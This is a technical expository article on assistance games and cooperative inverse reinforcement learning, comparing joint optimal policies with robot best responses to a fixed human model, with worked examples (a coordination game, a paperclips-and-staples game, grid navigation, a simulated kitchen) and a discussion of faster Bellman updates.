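# Joint optimal policies and robot best responses to a fixed human policy in assistance games

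## Two ways to solve an assistance game

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine with a shared goal that only the person knows. She might want coffee rather than tea, for example. The machine watches what she does, infers what she probably wants, and tries to help. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the model to study value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what its user wants rather than a faulty description of it.

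The model has two origins. In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues described a "hidden-goal" decision problem, in which an assistant helps a person whose goal it cannot see and treats that person as part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead made the person a player with choices of her own. It built on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) from behaviour assumed to be optimal or nearly so. The paper identified two problems with using IRL directly. A robot that infers a person's taste for coffee and adopts it would want coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as she can while the robot watches teaches it poorly. In the paper's game, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot receives the same reward as the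 human, so it does well when she gets her coffee, and she has a reason to teach it.

A designer can solve an assistance game by finding the pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, that does best when both follow it. Alternatively, the designer can assume a fixed human policy and find the robot's best response to it. The two methods give the same robot policy if the human follows her half of the best pair, but the results can differ greatly if she doesn't.

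### The game itself

An assistance game has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the robot, A_R;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives the reward in state s for the two actions when the parameter is θ;
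- a probability distribution P_0 over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The starting state and θ are drawn from P_0. The human sees both, but the robot sees only the state. Both players know P_0, so the robot starts with a prior belief about θ, which the human also knows. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. They both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) and see each other's action, and then the game moves to the next state.

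A policy is a rule that says what a player does given what that player has seen and knows. The human's policy, π_H, takes in the history of states and actions together with θ. The robot's policy, π_R, takes in the history alone. Rewards do not appear in that history, or the robot could often read θ off its own score. The value of a pair of policies is their expected return,

J(π_H, π_R) = E[R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …],

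where R_t is the shared reward at step t and the expectation runs over the draw of θ, the chance events in the world and any randomness in the policies. Because J averages over θ, a pair can score well on it while serving a rare goal badly.

Papers differ in the details of the game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, let the human move first at each step, so that the robot can respond to her action at once. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, let each player see only part of the world. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, assume that the human's policy depends only on the current state and θ, not on the history. They justify this with a result from the 2016 paper, but that result is a little weaker than they need. It guarantees an optimal pair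 of policies that depends on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so a human following her policy in that pair may have to keep track of what the robot has inferred so far.

### Joint optimum, best response, equilibrium

The joint optimal policy pair is the pair (π_H, π_R) with the highest J. A best response to a human policy π_H is a robot policy that maximizes J while π_H stays fixed, and the human's best response to a robot policy is defined the same way. A Nash equilibrium is a pair in which each policy is a best response to the other, so neither player can increase J by changing only its own policy.

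Every joint optimum is a Nash equilibrium. Both players receive the same reward, so if one could gain by switching policies alone, the switch would raise J and the original pair would not have been optimal. But a Nash equilibrium need not be a joint optimum. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013) gives a counterexample in which two agents each go left or right and earn 1 if they end up in the same place. If each tosses a fair coin, neither can do better by changing alone, but they earn 1/2 on average, whereas they would earn 1 by agreeing on a side.

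Any assistance game can be pictured as a table with a row for each complete human policy, a column for each complete robot policy, and the value of J for each pair in its cell. The joint optimum is the cell with the largest value in the whole table. The robot's best response to a fixed human policy is the column with the largest value in that policy's row. Most of the problems that arise between the two solutions already appear in a table with four cells.

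### A game with four cells

Suppose the human and the robot each choose A or B at the same time, without communicating. If both choose A they earn 10, if both choose B they earn 6, and if their choices differ they earn nothing.

| | Robot plays A | Robot plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Human plays A | 10 | 0 |
| Human plays B | 0 | 6 |

Both players know every number in the table and there is no hidden θ, so whatever goes wrong does not come from the robot's ignorance of the goal.

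Both matching cells are equilibria, because a player who switches alone lowers the reward from 10 to 0 if both had chosen A, and from 6 to 0 if both had chosen B. Only the cell where both choose A is the joint optimum. In a third equilibrium, each player picks A with probability 3/8, and the expected reward is 3.75, less than either match gives.

In the joint optimum, the robot plays A. If the human plays B, the robot earns 0 by playing A but would earn 6 by playing B. If the human plays A with probability p, the robot earns 10p on average by playing A and 6(1 − p) by playing B, so A is better when p > 3/8.

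The same calculation can lead a sensible person to play B even though A has the higher reward. If she thinks the chance that the robot plays A is below 3/8, B is her best choice, and she might well think that after years with an older machine that could only do B. The players can also fail to coordinate when both are eager to adapt. Suppose the human starts with B and the robot with A, and each then plays the best response to the other's last move. In the next round she plays A and the robot plays B, then they swap back, and they get no reward for as long as this continues. Boutilier gives an example in which two agents who count each other's past moves both switch at once in this way. Their counts are then equal, so they choose at random again and have another chance to coordinate.

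### The chain of inequalities

For any human policy, the three quantities that matter always stand in the same order. Write π_R^opt for the robot's half of the joint optimum, BR(π_H) for the robot's best response to π_H, and J_max for the value of the joint optimum. Then, for every π_H,

J(π_H, π_R^opt) ≤ J(π_H, BR(π_H)) ≤ J_max.

BR(π_H) achieves the highest reward of any robot policy paired with π_H, so it does at least as well as π_R^opt. No pair of policies achieves more than J_max, so neither does (π_H, BR(π_H)).

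In the four-cell game J_max is 10 whatever the human does, and the other two terms depend on how often she plays A:

| Chance that the human plays A | Robot plays its half of the optimum (A) | Robot plays B | Robot plays its best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3/8 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

When the human plays A a quarter of the time, the chain is 2.5 ≤ 4.5 ≤ 10. The pair earns 2.5 points if the robot plays its half of the optimal joint policy, 4.5 if it plays its best response to her policy, and 10 if both play the optimal joint policy. A designer who gives the robot its half of the optimal joint policy therefore gives up 2 points. The robot can't gain the other 5.5 points unless she changes her policy.

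When the human plays π_H, the best response BR(π_H) never does worse than the optimal half and sometimes does much better. But computing it requires π_H, which a designer never has. The designer has only a human model, an assumed policy that stands in for hers, and the chain gives no guarantee for a best response to the wrong model. Suppose the model has her always playing B when in fact she always plays A. The robot then plays B and earns 0, while the optimal half would have earned 10.

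Small errors in the model do less harm. If the model and the real human give values of J that differ by at most ε for every robot policy, then the best response to the model falls short of the true best response by at most 2ε, because the model's value for the chosen policy may be up to ε too high and its value for the true best response up to ε too low. For example, if the model puts her chance of playing A at 0.3 and the true chance is 0.45, the robot plays B and gets 3.3 when it could have had 4.5. The condition is hard to meet because it covers every robot policy. A model built from watching people work alone may accurately predict how they work alone and still be quite wrong about how they act around a machine that does something they have never seen.

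The joint optimum also relies on a model of the human. Because the optimal pair is an equilibrium, π_R^opt is a best response to a human who plays her half of it. A designer who installs π_R^opt therefore makes the demanding assumption that the human has found the optimal pair and trusts the robot to have found the same one.

The robot should play its half of the optimal pair, π_R^opt, if the human learns how it behaves and then plays her best response, because π_R^opt is the policy whose best response from her is worth the most. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to shrink the search for the best pair by searching only over the assistant's policies and matching each with the human's best response. In the four-cell game, a robot that always plays A will eventually bring such a person over to A, while a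 robot that plays B to suit her will keep her at B. If she takes n rounds to switch, the pair loses 6 points in each of those rounds compared with playing B and gains 4 points a round afterwards, so the robot needs another 1.5n rounds to break even.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a version in which the same two players meet over many rounds and θ may change between rounds. They measure failure by the gap between what the players earn and what the best joint policy would have earned, the value at the right-hand end of the chain. They distinguish two difficulties, computation and coordination. With ten possible goals and ten actions for each player, there are 10^10 human policies and as many assistant policies, so there are 10^20 pairs. They prove that no fast learning algorithm can reliably earn more than a 1 − 1/e share (about 63%) of the best pair's reward, unless two classes of problems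 that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. Coordination would remain difficult even on infinitely fast computers, because two players who learn separately still have to arrive at policies that fit each other. In the four-cell game, computation is trivial and coordination is the only difficulty.

### What the 2016 paper left open

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew about this difficulty. Most of their theory concerns the optimal pair, which they show can be computed by solving a planning problem for a single agent, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). But they describe the pair as the best the human and the robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human observes θ, and they add that computing it is not the same as "solving" the game. The timing matters because if the two could meet after she learned θ, she could simply tell the robot,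 and the game would be pointless. Instead, they must agree beforehand on a code, a rule for what each of her actions will mean under each possible goal, and people do not usually do this with their machines.

They are cautious because a real robot has to cope with coordination problems and with uncertainty about its partner's strategy. In a footnote, they say the coordination problem arises in games with several optimal pairs, and they leave it to future work. Such ties are common. Emmons and colleagues point out that a game may have several optimal pairs because the players may have several ways to communicate, and two buttons that work equally well as a signal are enough to produce a tie. But the problem can also arise when there is only one optimal pair. The four-cell game has exactly one, and a robot that plays its half of that pair still earns nothing with a human who plays B.

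For the coordination problem they cite Boutilier (1999), *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*. He argues that when players may fail to coordinate, it is hard to say what a situation is worth, and so hard to plan whether to seek or avoid it. Suppose the two players could take a sure 5 points instead of playing the four-cell game. If they are certain to coordinate on A, the game is worth 10 and they should play. If they would end up in the mixed equilibrium, it is worth 3.75 and they should take the 5. Boutilier's remedy is to add the current state of the coordination mechanism to the description of the world, so that the agents can consider their chances of coordinating when they plan and avoid coordination problems that are not worth the risk.

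In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say more bluntly that optimal pairs are "only part of the story", since the calculation assumes that someone can program both actors, and one of them is a person. They ask for research on how two independent actors arrive at policies that are best responses to each other. Even a full account of that process would not settle the four-cell game, where B and B are best responses to each other and give a payoff of 6.

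Ten years on, researchers still use the word "solving" for both things. For Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, it means finding the pair of strategies that maximises J. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same J, but for them it means computing the assistant's best response to a fixed model of the human. The second procedure sometimes leads to the first result. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start from a human who acts as if she were alone, let the robot respond to her, then let her respond to that robot, then let the robot respond once more. They prove that for a certain class of games this single extra round reaches an optimal pair. The result depends on both the class of games and the starting point. If the human in the four-cell game starts by playing B, the robot responds with B, she responds with B, and they stay there.

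## A paperclips-and-staples game in which expert demonstration is not the best policy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate their theory with a game small enough to solve by hand. Like Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's procedure, the example starts from a human who acts as if she were alone. A person who wants office supplies makes two items herself while a robot watches, and then the robot makes a large batch without her. The game models apprenticeship learning, in which a robot learns a task from a person's demonstrations and then carries it out alone.

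The rules are:

- the human makes two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips;
- the robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each item, or 90 paperclips;
- a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1;
- the robot starts with a uniform prior, so every value of θ is equally likely;
- the shared reward is the total value of everything the two of them make.

The robot makes 90 items if it specialises and 100 if it splits its effort, so splitting is better only if the human values the two products about equally. Her own two items are worth at most 2 points, while the robot's batch can be worth as many as 90, but her items are the robot's only evidence about θ.

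### Why the robot acts on its mean belief

By the time the robot acts, it has some probability distribution over θ. Call the mean of that distribution m. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q, and the expected value of this is

mp + (1 − m)q.

The robot's best batch depends only on the mean of its belief about θ. A robot that is certain θ is 0.3 should therefore make the same batch as one that thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a 2007 theorem by Ramachandran and Amir to prove more generally that, in the phase where the robot works alone, it should do whatever would be best if θ equaled its mean under the robot's belief.

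The argument requires the reward to be linear in θ, as it is here; otherwise the robot has to average the reward function itself. It also requires that the robot have no more chances to learn. If the human could still answer questions, a robot with a wide spread of beliefs might do better to ask before making anything, so the spread would matter.

The expected value is 90(1 − m) for 90 staples, 50 for 50 of each, and 90m for 90 paperclips. The robot therefore makes 50 of each when m is between 4/9 and 5/9, 90 staples when m is lower, and 90 paperclips when m is higher. With no evidence, m is 1/2, so the robot makes 50 of each.

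The mean m depends on both what the human made and the policy the robot thinks she follows. In the paper's example, the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when θ is in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. If the robot knows this and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 1/3 and acts as though θ were 1/6. If she followed a different policy, the same two staples could give a different mean.

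### Inverse reinforcement learning as a best response

Most work on apprenticeship learning assumes that the demonstrator is an expert, which here means that she makes whichever two items are worth most to her and ignores what the robot will conclude from her choice. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. So an expert makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2.

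The robot's best response to her follows from Bayes' rule:

| The robot sees | It concludes | Mean m | Value of 90 staples | Value of 50 of each | Value of 90 paperclips | It makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | θ is below 1/2 | 1/4 | 67.5 | 50 | 22.5 | 90 staples |
| one of each | θ is 1/2 | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 50 of each |
| two paperclips | θ is above 1/2 | 3/4 | 22.5 | 50 | 67.5 | 90 paperclips |

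This is IRL, since the robot infers θ from behaviour it takes to be optimal, then makes the best batch for its resulting belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue more broadly that many IRL algorithms amount to estimating θ for a best response to some fixed human policy. Some algorithms keep every reward function that would make the behaviour optimal and choose among them by a rule of thumb. Others assume the human is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value). Choosing an IRL algorithm therefore also means choosing a human model, even if the designer doesn't realise it.

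### The human's best response

Now suppose the human knows how the robot will respond. Her choice of two items settles the robot's batch as well, so she is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips. These are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. She should make one of each whenever 51 is at least as large as both of the others:

- 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ) when θ ≥ 41/92, which is about 0.446;
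- 51 ≥ 92θ when θ ≤ 51/92, which is about 0.554.

So her best response is to make one paperclip and one staple for every θ in [41/92, 51/92], whereas an expert would do so only at θ = 1/2.

When θ = 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. As an expert she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot acts as though θ were 1/4 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1 and the robot's 50 of each are worth 50, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 points in her own batch and gains 4.1 in the robot's. The expert's demonstration does worse because she makes the same two staples whether θ is 0.49 or 0.01, so the robot cannot tell a slight preference from a strong one.

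The same trade-off holds for any θ below 1/2, and in mirror image above it. Making one of each lowers the value of her own items by 1 − 2θ and changes the value of the robot's batch by 90θ − 40. The net change is 92θ − 41, which is positive only when θ is above 41/92. If only the robot's batch counted, 50 of each would be better from 4/9 upwards, a slightly lower threshold. Between the two thresholds, she would like the robot to make 50 of each, but signalling this by making one of each would lose more value on her own items than it would gain on the robot's batch.

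Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a theorem that in some apprenticeship games, the human's best response to a robot running IRL is not the expert behaviour that the robot assumes. In these games, br(br(π_E)) ≠ π_E, where π_E is the expert policy and br gives a best response, so the expert policy and the robot's best response to it are not a Nash equilibrium. A human who knows that the robot is learning from her has a reason to deviate from the expert policy. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), presents the same game and uses the term "pedagogic equilibrium" for the kind of equilibrium that this pair lacks.

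The theorem depends on how the robot responds to an action that it should never see. Under a uniform prior, θ is exactly 1/2 with probability zero, so an expert makes one of each with probability zero, and the robot's response to that action doesn't affect its expected reward. A robot policy that responds to one of each by making 90 staples would therefore also be a best response to the expert. Acting as an expert would be a best response to that policy, so the two would be in equilibrium. The paper's robot instead treats the action as a sign that θ is 1/2, which is sensible. If the prior gave any weight to exactly 1/2, or if the robot allowed for a human who sometimes makes one of each by mistake and is equally likely to do so on either side of 1/2, then making 50 of each would be the only best response.

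### Checking the equilibrium and what teaching is worth

Once the robot knows that she teaches, it infers from two staples that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22. Making 90 staples is then worth about 69.9, against 50 for the even batch. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is in the interval around 1/2, so the mean is 1/2 and 50 of each is best. By symmetry, it responds to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips. The robot's beliefs have changed, but its actions have not. Her policy was already a best response to those actions, so the teaching human and this robot are in Nash equilibrium.

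This pair of policies is also jointly optimal. The robot can respond to each of three demonstrations in three ways, so it has 27 possible policies, and the other 26 all earn less, even when the human plays her best response. Some of them also form equilibria with her best response to them, such as a crossed code in which she makes two staples to ask for paperclips (discussed further in the section on buttons and levers).

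The averages over all θ are calculated from the payoffs and do not come from the paper. With an expert human, the pair earns 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ, which averages 92 × 3/4 = 69. With a teaching human, the pair earns the same except when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The extra reward rises from zero at both ends of this interval to 5 points in the middle, so the average gain is the area of a triangle, 1/2 × 10/92 × 5 ≈ 0.27, and the pair averages about 69.27.

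| When the human makes one of each | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| only at θ = 1/2 (expert) | 69.00 |
| for θ from 41/92 to 51/92 (best response) | 69.27 |
| for θ from 1/3 to 2/3 | 68.11 |

The robot's policy is the same in every row. A robot that ignored the human's demonstration and made 50 of each would earn 51.5 with an expert, so nearly all of the benefit comes from ordinary IRL. Teaching adds about 0.4% to the total, and even a robot that knew θ exactly would earn only about 69.28. In the last row, a human who makes one of each for the whole middle third does worse than one who doesn't teach at all, because for some of those values of θ she would be better off with 90 of one item than with 50 of each.

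In this game, the robot's best response to an expert is also its half of the joint optimal policy. A designer who assumes an expert therefore loses nothing, whether the human turns out to be an expert or a teacher, and only a change in the human's behaviour can recover the missing 0.27 points. In larger games the robot's policy may have to change too, because it may need to interpret a teacher's actions differently from an expert's.

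A single game is enough to prove that expert demonstration is not always the best policy, but it doesn't show how much the choice of policy usually matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate this.

### Teaching a robot to navigate

The simulated robot starts in the middle of a grid and moves around it. The reward at each position is a weighted sum of features. Each feature is highest at a known location and fades with distance, and θ is the list of weights, each between −1 and 1. For the first half of the game, the human steers the robot while it learns. Then the robot starts again from a random position and steers itself.

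The robot uses maximum-entropy IRL, a method that assumes better paths are exponentially more likely than worse ones. The method leads the robot to look for weights that would produce the feature counts it saw, meaning the total amount of each feature along the demonstrated path. The experiment compares two simulated humans. The expert collects as much reward as she can during the demonstration. The instructive demonstrator uses an approximate best response to the robot's algorithm and picks the path τ that maximises

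φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the feature count of the path, and φ_θ is the average feature count that the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward she collects on the way. The second penalises a path that would look to the robot like the work of someone with different weights, and η sets the balance between the two. The researchers chose η by cross-validation before the game began. She cares about the reward the robot will later lose by having the wrong weights, but calculating that takes a lot of computation, so the distance between feature counts is used instead.

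In the paper's illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the best spot on the grid and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where the maximum is. The instructive path visits both areas of high reward and gives the robot a much better estimate of rewards across the whole grid, which is useful because the robot may start its own run anywhere.

The full experiment used 500 random settings of θ, with either 3 or 10 features, and gave both demonstrators the same settings. The main measure was regret, the reward that the robot loses by acting on its inferred weights when it could have acted on the true ones. The researchers also measured how far the robot's predicted paths were from those that the true weights would predict (a KL divergence), and the distance between the inferred and true rewards. Hadfield-Menell prints the averages in his dissertation, and lower is better in every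 column:

| Features | Demonstrator | Regret | KL divergence | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations removed about 98% of the regret with 3 features and about 73% with 10. The differences were statistically significant on all three measures (p < .0001 for each). The researchers interpret the smaller gaps in the last two columns with 10 features as a sign that more features are harder to teach. With 10 features, teaching greatly reduced regret even though the error in the robot's estimate of the rewards fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. The robot apparently learned the parts of θ that affect where it should go and stayed wrong about much of the rest.

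So the gain from teaching is large here, compared with a fraction of a percent in the office-supplies game. An expert who sits on the best spot gives the robot very little information, whereas in the office-supplies game the robot can learn what to make for most values of θ even from an expert's demonstration.

In a follow-up, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expects the human to be, using a parameter λ that plays the same role as β in a Boltzmann-rational model. At λ = 0 the robot expects her to move at random, so it learns nothing about θ from her path. At very high λ it expects a perfect path, but many values of θ have the same perfect path, so she can't show the robot which one is hers. An instructive demonstrator needs the robot to draw different conclusions from slightly different paths, and a robot that expects perfection can interpret only a few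 paths. Regret in this experiment was lowest at intermediate values of λ, so a high λ may be a poor choice even for a skilled user.

### From simulated teachers to people

Both demonstrators in the experiment are programs. The instructive one is given θ as a list of numbers and is programmed with the robot's IRL algorithm, so it can calculate what behavior that algorithm expects. The results therefore show what a person would gain by teaching well, but not whether people teach this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless predict that experienced users of apprenticeship systems will give demonstrations designed for fast learning rather than maximum reward. They warn designers to expect this, since wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing software bugs.

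Everyday experience gives the prediction some plausibility. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), the paper's lead author said that IRL assumes the person does not know the robot is watching, and that in many settings people who know they are being watched change their behaviour to be more informative. He also gave a reason to doubt that they will do so optimally: a person's policy is "not arbitrary or controllable" but limited by biology, training and upbringing. To choose optimally, a person with θ = 0.49 has to notice that her honest first choice will mislead the robot, work out how the robot will interpret the alternative, and trust the robot to interpret it that way. The section on teaching by demonstration looks at what people do when researchers ask them to teach.

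## Cooking together when the robot does not know the recipe

In the office-supplies game, the human acts once, then the robot acts once, and a page of arithmetic is enough to find the best pair of policies. Cooking together is harder to analyse because the two act side by side for several turns, and each of the human's actions both advances the meal and gives the robot evidence about what she wants. Finding the joint optimum takes an algorithm. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) offered one built on a psychological model of choice, and *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) made the computation much faster.

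Both groups tested their methods in a simulated kitchen. In the 2018 version, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes per turn, or wait. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat; tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The players earn a reward of 1 if they make the recipe the human wants and 0 otherwise. The human cannot name the recipe, an assumption meant to reflect how hard it is for people to specify what they want.

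### An imagined coordinator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the two-player game to a POMDP with a single agent, an imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees what both players can see, which is the state of the kitchen and all past actions, but does not know the recipe. Each turn it gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every recipe, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to her own recipe and acts. Because the coordinator chose the rule, it can use Bayes' rule to update its belief about the recipe from her action. In this example, if she makes bread, the coordinator learns that she wants a sandwich. If the rule had been "make bread either way", the coordinator would have learned nothing about the recipe from her action.

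Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed the coordinator approach for teams in general in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). Any pair of policies corresponds to a sequence of rules that the coordinator could hand out. The players don't need a real coordinator, because each of them can do the coordinator's calculation from what both have seen. The coordinator's best strategy therefore gives the joint optimal pair, and the robot needs no memory beyond the current state and its belief about θ.

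Finding an optimal pair of policies here is easier than planning for a team in general. When team members see different things, the coordinator has to track everything each one might privately have seen, which grows with every turn. In an assistance game the only private information is θ, which never changes, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states however long the game lasts. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) that the general team problem is complete for NEXP, a class whose hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. POMDPs are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps not in polynomial time. This advantage depends on the human seeing everything. If she too sees only part of the world, finding an optimal pair is NEXP-hard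 in general, as Emmons and colleagues point out.

The reduced problem is still hard, partly because the coordinator has so many actions. Each one combines a rule for the human with an action for the robot, so there are

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

of them. With three ingredients and the option to wait, each player has 4 actions. With 4 recipes there are then 4⁴ = 256 possible rules and 1,024 coordinator actions, and a fifth recipe raises the number to 4,096. The robot itself only ever has 4 actions to choose from.

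### The modified Bellman update

Malik and colleagues removed the rules from the search. They start from value iteration, a standard way to solve a POMDP, which builds conditional plans for the robot by working backwards from the last turn. A conditional plan σ = (a_R, v) consists of an action to take now, a_R, and a list v that gives the next plan for each action the human might take. In one such plan, the robot makes meat now, then makes bread if the human makes tomatoes or does something else if she waits.

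For each plan σ, the algorithm stores the expected reward α_σ(s) of following σ from every combination s = (x, θ) of kitchen state and recipe. The robot doesn't know θ, so it scores a plan by averaging these values, weighted by its belief about the recipe.

One step of the modified update goes as follows:

1. Take a plan σ and a situation s = (x, θ).
2. For each human action a_H, find the plan v(a_H) that the robot would follow next, and compute the action's value to her, Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) α_v(a_H)(s′). The sum runs over next situations s′, and T is the probability of reaching each one.
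3. Assume she takes the best action, and set α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max Q_H(s, a_H, σ), with the maximum over a_H.
4. Repeat for every s, discard the plans that are not best at any belief, and move back one turn.

At the start of the game the robot picks the plan with the highest average value under its prior.

In the kitchen with 4 recipes, the coordinator has to consider 256 rules for the human, while the update compares 4 actions for each of 4 recipes. The update still finds the best rule because, once the robot's plan is fixed, the value of a rule is a sum over recipes, where each term is the probability of a recipe times the value of the action the rule assigns to it. Each term depends on one entry of the rule, so the update can choose the best action for each recipe separately. This works because the plan specifies the robot's response to each action. If it specified a response to each belief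 instead, changing what the human does when she wants soup would also change what that action implies about sandwiches, and the entries would no longer be independent.

A block-building game from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac is small enough to do by hand. The human and the robot have already stacked two blocks. Each adds one more, either at the side or on top, and the human goes first. She wants one of two shapes: "wide", which needs two blocks at the side, or "mixed", which needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A plan for the robot is a response to each of her two moves, so there are four plans:

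| Robot's response if she plays side | Robot's response if she plays top | Value if she wants wide | Value if she wants mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 (she plays side) | 2 (she plays top) |
| side | top | 2 (she plays side) | 0 (either move) |
| top | side | 0 (either move) | 2 (either move) |
| top | top | 0 (she plays side) | 2 (she plays side) |

The plan in the top row is best whatever the robot believes. We got the human's rule, side for wide and top for mixed, by taking the maximum in step 3, without listing possible rules. This robot puts its block at the side whatever the human does, so only she adapts.

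In the kitchen, Malik and colleagues compared the running time of ordinary value iteration on the coordinator's problem with that of their version. With two ingredients, they found:

| Recipes | Ordinary value iteration | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
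| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the ordinary method had not finished after two hours, while the method with the new update took five seconds. The update can also be used in approximate solvers for larger games. With 4 ingredients and 4 recipes, a tree-search solver with the update reached an average value of 0.63 in 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 without it.

The update removes the search over the human's rules but not over the robot's plans. With four actions each, there are more than four trillion three-turn plans before any are discarded. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved a 63% limit on fast algorithms for repeated play, and the difficulty behind it is already present in a single round. Suppose the human's action is only one of k signals, and each robot action satisfies some subset of the possible goals. The best robot policy then picks k actions that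 together satisfy as many goals as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than about 63% of the best answer is NP-hard. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still call planning over beliefs intractable for a robot that has to compute while it works. Laidlaw and colleagues count the 2018 kitchen among the small-scale assistance games, which have around ten or fewer possible reward parameters.

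### A human who sometimes errs

Step 3 assumes that the human never makes a mistake. To relax this, Malik and colleagues replace the maximum by an average over what she might do:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) Q_H(s, a_H, σ).

Here π_H can be any rule that turns her Q-values into action probabilities. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational rule applied to Q_H, where a higher β means fewer mistakes.

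The designer has now fixed how she responds, but not what she does. If the robot's plan changes, her Q-values change, and so does her behaviour. The solution therefore lies between the joint optimum, where she is free to play any policy, and the best response to a fixed policy, where she does the same thing whatever the robot plans. (If her choices ignored the robot altogether, she would simply be part of its environment, as in the pie-baking case below.)

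The four-cell game from the first section, where the reward is 10 if both play A and 6 if both play B, shows that planning with a noisy human model is closer to finding a joint optimal policy than to finding a best response to a fixed human policy. With β = 0.1, a human who expects the robot to play A plays A herself 73% of the time, so the expected reward is about 7.3. If she expects B, she plays B 65% of the time, and the expected reward is about 3.9. The robot therefore plays A, as it does for every other β, and gets no reward with a person who plays B out of habit. The model allows for human mistakes but assumes that the human knows the robot's plan, which a habitual B player doesn't.

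The noise also weakens the guarantee of optimality. Suppose the right action is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0, with β = 1. She almost never chooses the wrong action, so the average value is very nearly 10. If the robot finds a better response to the wrong action, raising its value to 8, she chooses it about 12% of the time and the average falls to 9.76. A plan that handles her mistakes badly can therefore be better overall, and step 4 may have discarded it. With a human who always maximises, improving the robot's response to one of her actions can never lower the value, which is why the proof works for her.

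### Soup or salad

Fisac and colleagues had already used a Boltzmann-rational human, in a formulation that tracks the robot's belief b explicitly. She sees the robot's move before choosing her own, since people can often tell what a robot is about to do from how it starts. She then picks a_H with probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)), and the robot updates its belief by

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ).

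The two formulas depend on each other because her Q-values depend on what the robot will do next, which depends on b′, and b′ depends on how likely she was to choose her action under each recipe. A solution is a fixed point, where her choice probabilities lead to belief updates that lead back to the same choice probabilities. There may be several fixed points, a problem discussed in the section on buttons and levers. The algorithm finds one for each state and belief, working back from the end of the game.

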